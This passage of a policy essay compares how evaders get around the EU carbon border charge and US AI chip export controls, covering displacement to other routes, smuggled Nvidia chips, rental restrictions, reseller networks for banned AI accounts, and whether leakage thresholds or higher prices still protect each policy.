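The carbon charge has a milder equivalent. A national authority can revoke an importer's authorised status, which stops the importer from bringing in more than 50 tonnes a year. Both sanctions are a threat to a company that plans to stay in business, but not to someone who set one up for a few shipments and has no future trade to lose.

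### When one route closes

Penalties can also push evaders towards another route, which economists and criminologists call displacement. The amount of displacement depends on the cost of the next-best route, which can be close to that of the first. At $2 an hour, renting an H100 for three years costs about $52,600. At the server price in the EarthMade case, an H100 costs about $35,000 new and $53,000 to $70,000 on the black market, before electricity. A Chinese lab that can no longer rent might therefore turn to smugglers without paying much more, if the smugglers could supply enough chips.

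The H20 ban of April to July 2025 is the most frequently cited example. Epoch AI estimates that the more than $1 billion of chips reportedly smuggled in those months had the computing power of about 44,000 H100s. In the roughly 14 months between the H20's introduction in 2024 and the ban, China had imported H20s equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, or about 47,000 a quarter. Smugglers therefore seem to have brought in almost as much computing power as the ban kept out. Epoch AI adds that demand for smuggled chips appeared to ease when the United States lifted the ban.

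The match is less convincing than it looks, because nobody has a comparable count from just before the ban. Epoch AI's model implies that smugglers brought in about 52,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2024, including undetected chips, so $1 billion of chips may not have been a surge. Nvidia's B200, the most sought-after chip on the black market, was also reaching the market that spring. Chinese companies could not have bought it lawfully even without the H20 ban, so some of the smuggling would have happened anyway.

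Other cases show displacement more clearly. The United States cut Huawei off from the chipmaker TSMC in 2020, but in 2024 researchers found parts made by TSMC inside a Huawei AI processor. According to the House committee, Sophgo, another Chinese chip designer, had ordered nearly three million of these parts as if they were its own. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei. After BIS listed one of its customers, Applied Materials moved assembly to South Korea, wrongly believing that this took the equipment outside the rules. Chinese aluminium foil began reaching the EU through Thailand after the EU extended its duty to altered foil.

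Distillers and other users in China also found new ways to get access when American AI companies tightened their checks on accounts. The House committee describes resellers that advertise to people whom American platforms have repeatedly banned. One reseller supplies more than 70 smaller ones and handles over $1 million of usage a day. When a company closes an account, the user can switch to another account at very little cost.

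Some controls have held. In 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, kept the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. These use extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML, makes them. The House committee reports that China still cannot produce the most advanced chips in volume. The control did displace some activity to ASML's older machines, which Chinese factories have reportedly upgraded with second-hand parts to make chips a generation or so behind. But the control worked because this substitute was clearly worse.

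Labs also seem unable to replace everything they lose. Z.AI reportedly missed a release date partly because of new safeguards against distillation, and people at Moonshot expected longer gaps between major models if it lost its rented chips. Neither lab would have had much reason to expect a delay if smuggling could easily have replaced these losses.

### Following the product down the chain

Both regulators first controlled an input and later extended their rules to what people make with it. Some in Congress want to go further and restrict the copying of model outputs.

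| | Carbon charge | Chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| First control | Basic materials, charged from January 2026 | Chips and servers, October 2022 |
| Extension | 417 steel and aluminium goods, from January 2028 | Large rentals to Chinese companies, November 2026 |
| Still outside | About 2,000 other product codes that contain these materials | Small rentals and model outputs |

In both cases the first control created demand for another way around it. In its proposal, the European Commission explains that the risk of carbon leakage will probably shift from basic materials such as steel to goods further down the chain as the charge rises. The original regulation had already required the Commission to look for such goods, and the Commission chose them by cost, trade and emissions without waiting for factories to move. BIS, by contrast, restricted renting only after Chinese companies had set up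 large deployments abroad.

Carbon accounts for less of a product's price further down the supply chain, so importers gain less by evading the charge and the EU has less to collect. The Commission estimated that its own, shorter list of goods would raise only €0.58 billion a year by 2030, while applying the charge to some 7,700 more importers, about half of them small or medium-sized firms. At some point another product code will cost more to administer than it is worth, and the EU can reasonably stop adding more.

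The chip controls have no such stopping point. A rented B200 does the same work as one the customer owns, so the reward for evasion does not shrink at that step. Model outputs can be worth even more for their cost, since a few dollars' worth of answers may contain what another company needed thousands of chips to work out. Each extension brings the controls closer to what the United States wants to protect, the ability to build advanced AI, but also moves them further from goods that customs officers can stop.

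### How much leakage can each policy bear?

The EU limits the leakage it will accept from the 50-tonne threshold, which may exempt no more than 1% of the emissions in covered imports. The Commission must check this every year. In exchange, the exempt importers avoid administrative costs that the Commission estimates at €1.12 billion a year, or about €6,200 each.

This is a sensible trade because the harm from uncharged carbon is roughly proportional to the amount. The world emits about 40 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, so CBAM evasion could not noticeably change the damage each extra tonne does. If importers hide 5% of their emissions, the charge loses about 5% of its revenue and effect. Within a single market, the harm can be more than proportional. If a few cement importers save €20 a tonne by cheating and cut their prices, honest importers may have to cheat too or leave, and European plants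 could lose sales to all the importers who cheat.

The harm from smuggled chips may not rise in proportion to their number. Chips last for years, so shipments accumulate, and training a leading model takes many chips at once. Suppose a lab needs 100,000 H100-equivalents to compete, and its chips last five years. If it receives 10,000 a year, its stock levels off at 50,000, but at 20,000 a year it reaches 100,000. Halving the flow from 20,000 to 10,000 a year would therefore stop the lab from competing, whereas halving it from 200,000 to 100,000 would only delay the lab by about six months.

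On this argument, the United States could tolerate a lot of smuggling as long as no lab passed the threshold, but the threshold is rising. If the number of chips needed to compete doubled every year, a lab receiving 20,000 a year would fall further behind even as its stock grew. The total number of smuggled chips is also a poor guide to how many any one lab has. Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is comparable to what xAI, a leading American lab, had at the end of 2025, but the smuggled chips are spread among many buyers in China.

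A small share can matter if it reaches the right lab. The House committee cites reports that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips. Three thousand of them would match the computing power of about 7,500 H100s, or roughly 1% of Epoch AI's estimate. They could repeat the training of DeepSeek's V3 in about 16 days, though newer models need far more computing power. Even numbers of chips well below any threshold are useful for running finished models or for military research. The threshold argument is therefore a weak reason to ignore small shipments, although it explains why large ones deserve most of the attention.

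China's share of the world's computing power is the relevant figure for judging the American lead. Epoch AI's estimates imply that this share is about 8% and would be 5% to 6% without smuggled chips. Smuggling therefore gives China a large increase but still leaves it far behind the United States.

### Is it enough to raise China's costs?

Some supporters of the controls reply that the controls never needed to stop every chip. A penalty that fails to end smuggling still makes it more expensive, because smugglers charge for the risk. If they face a 25% chance of losing $4 million on each $1 million of servers, they will want at least $1 million extra from the buyer. At a premium of 50% to 100%, a Chinese lab gets half to two-thirds as many chips as an American lab with the same budget. At the prices Company-1 paid Supermicro, all the smuggled chips in Epoch AI's central estimate would have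 cost about $12 billion, so Chinese buyers may have paid an extra $6 billion to $12 billion. They also get no warranty and little technical support.

The leading labs, however, may be short of chips rather than money. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been funding. ByteDance was ready to commit to a $2.5 billion project in Malaysia. A higher price matters much less to companies like these than a limit on how many chips they can get. Most of the premium goes to smugglers, who can use it to expand, and high prices for Nvidia chips also help Huawei sell its own. The argument is more persuasive for universities and start-ups, which have to buy fewer chips when the price doubles.

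The same reasoning applies to the carbon charge. If forged papers and middlemen cost an importer €60 for every €80 of the charge it avoids, European steelmakers keep three-quarters of their protection, even though the EU collects nothing. Resource shuffling preserves much less of that protection, because an exporter that already has a clean plant near a port can redirect its steel to the EU for a few euros a tonne.
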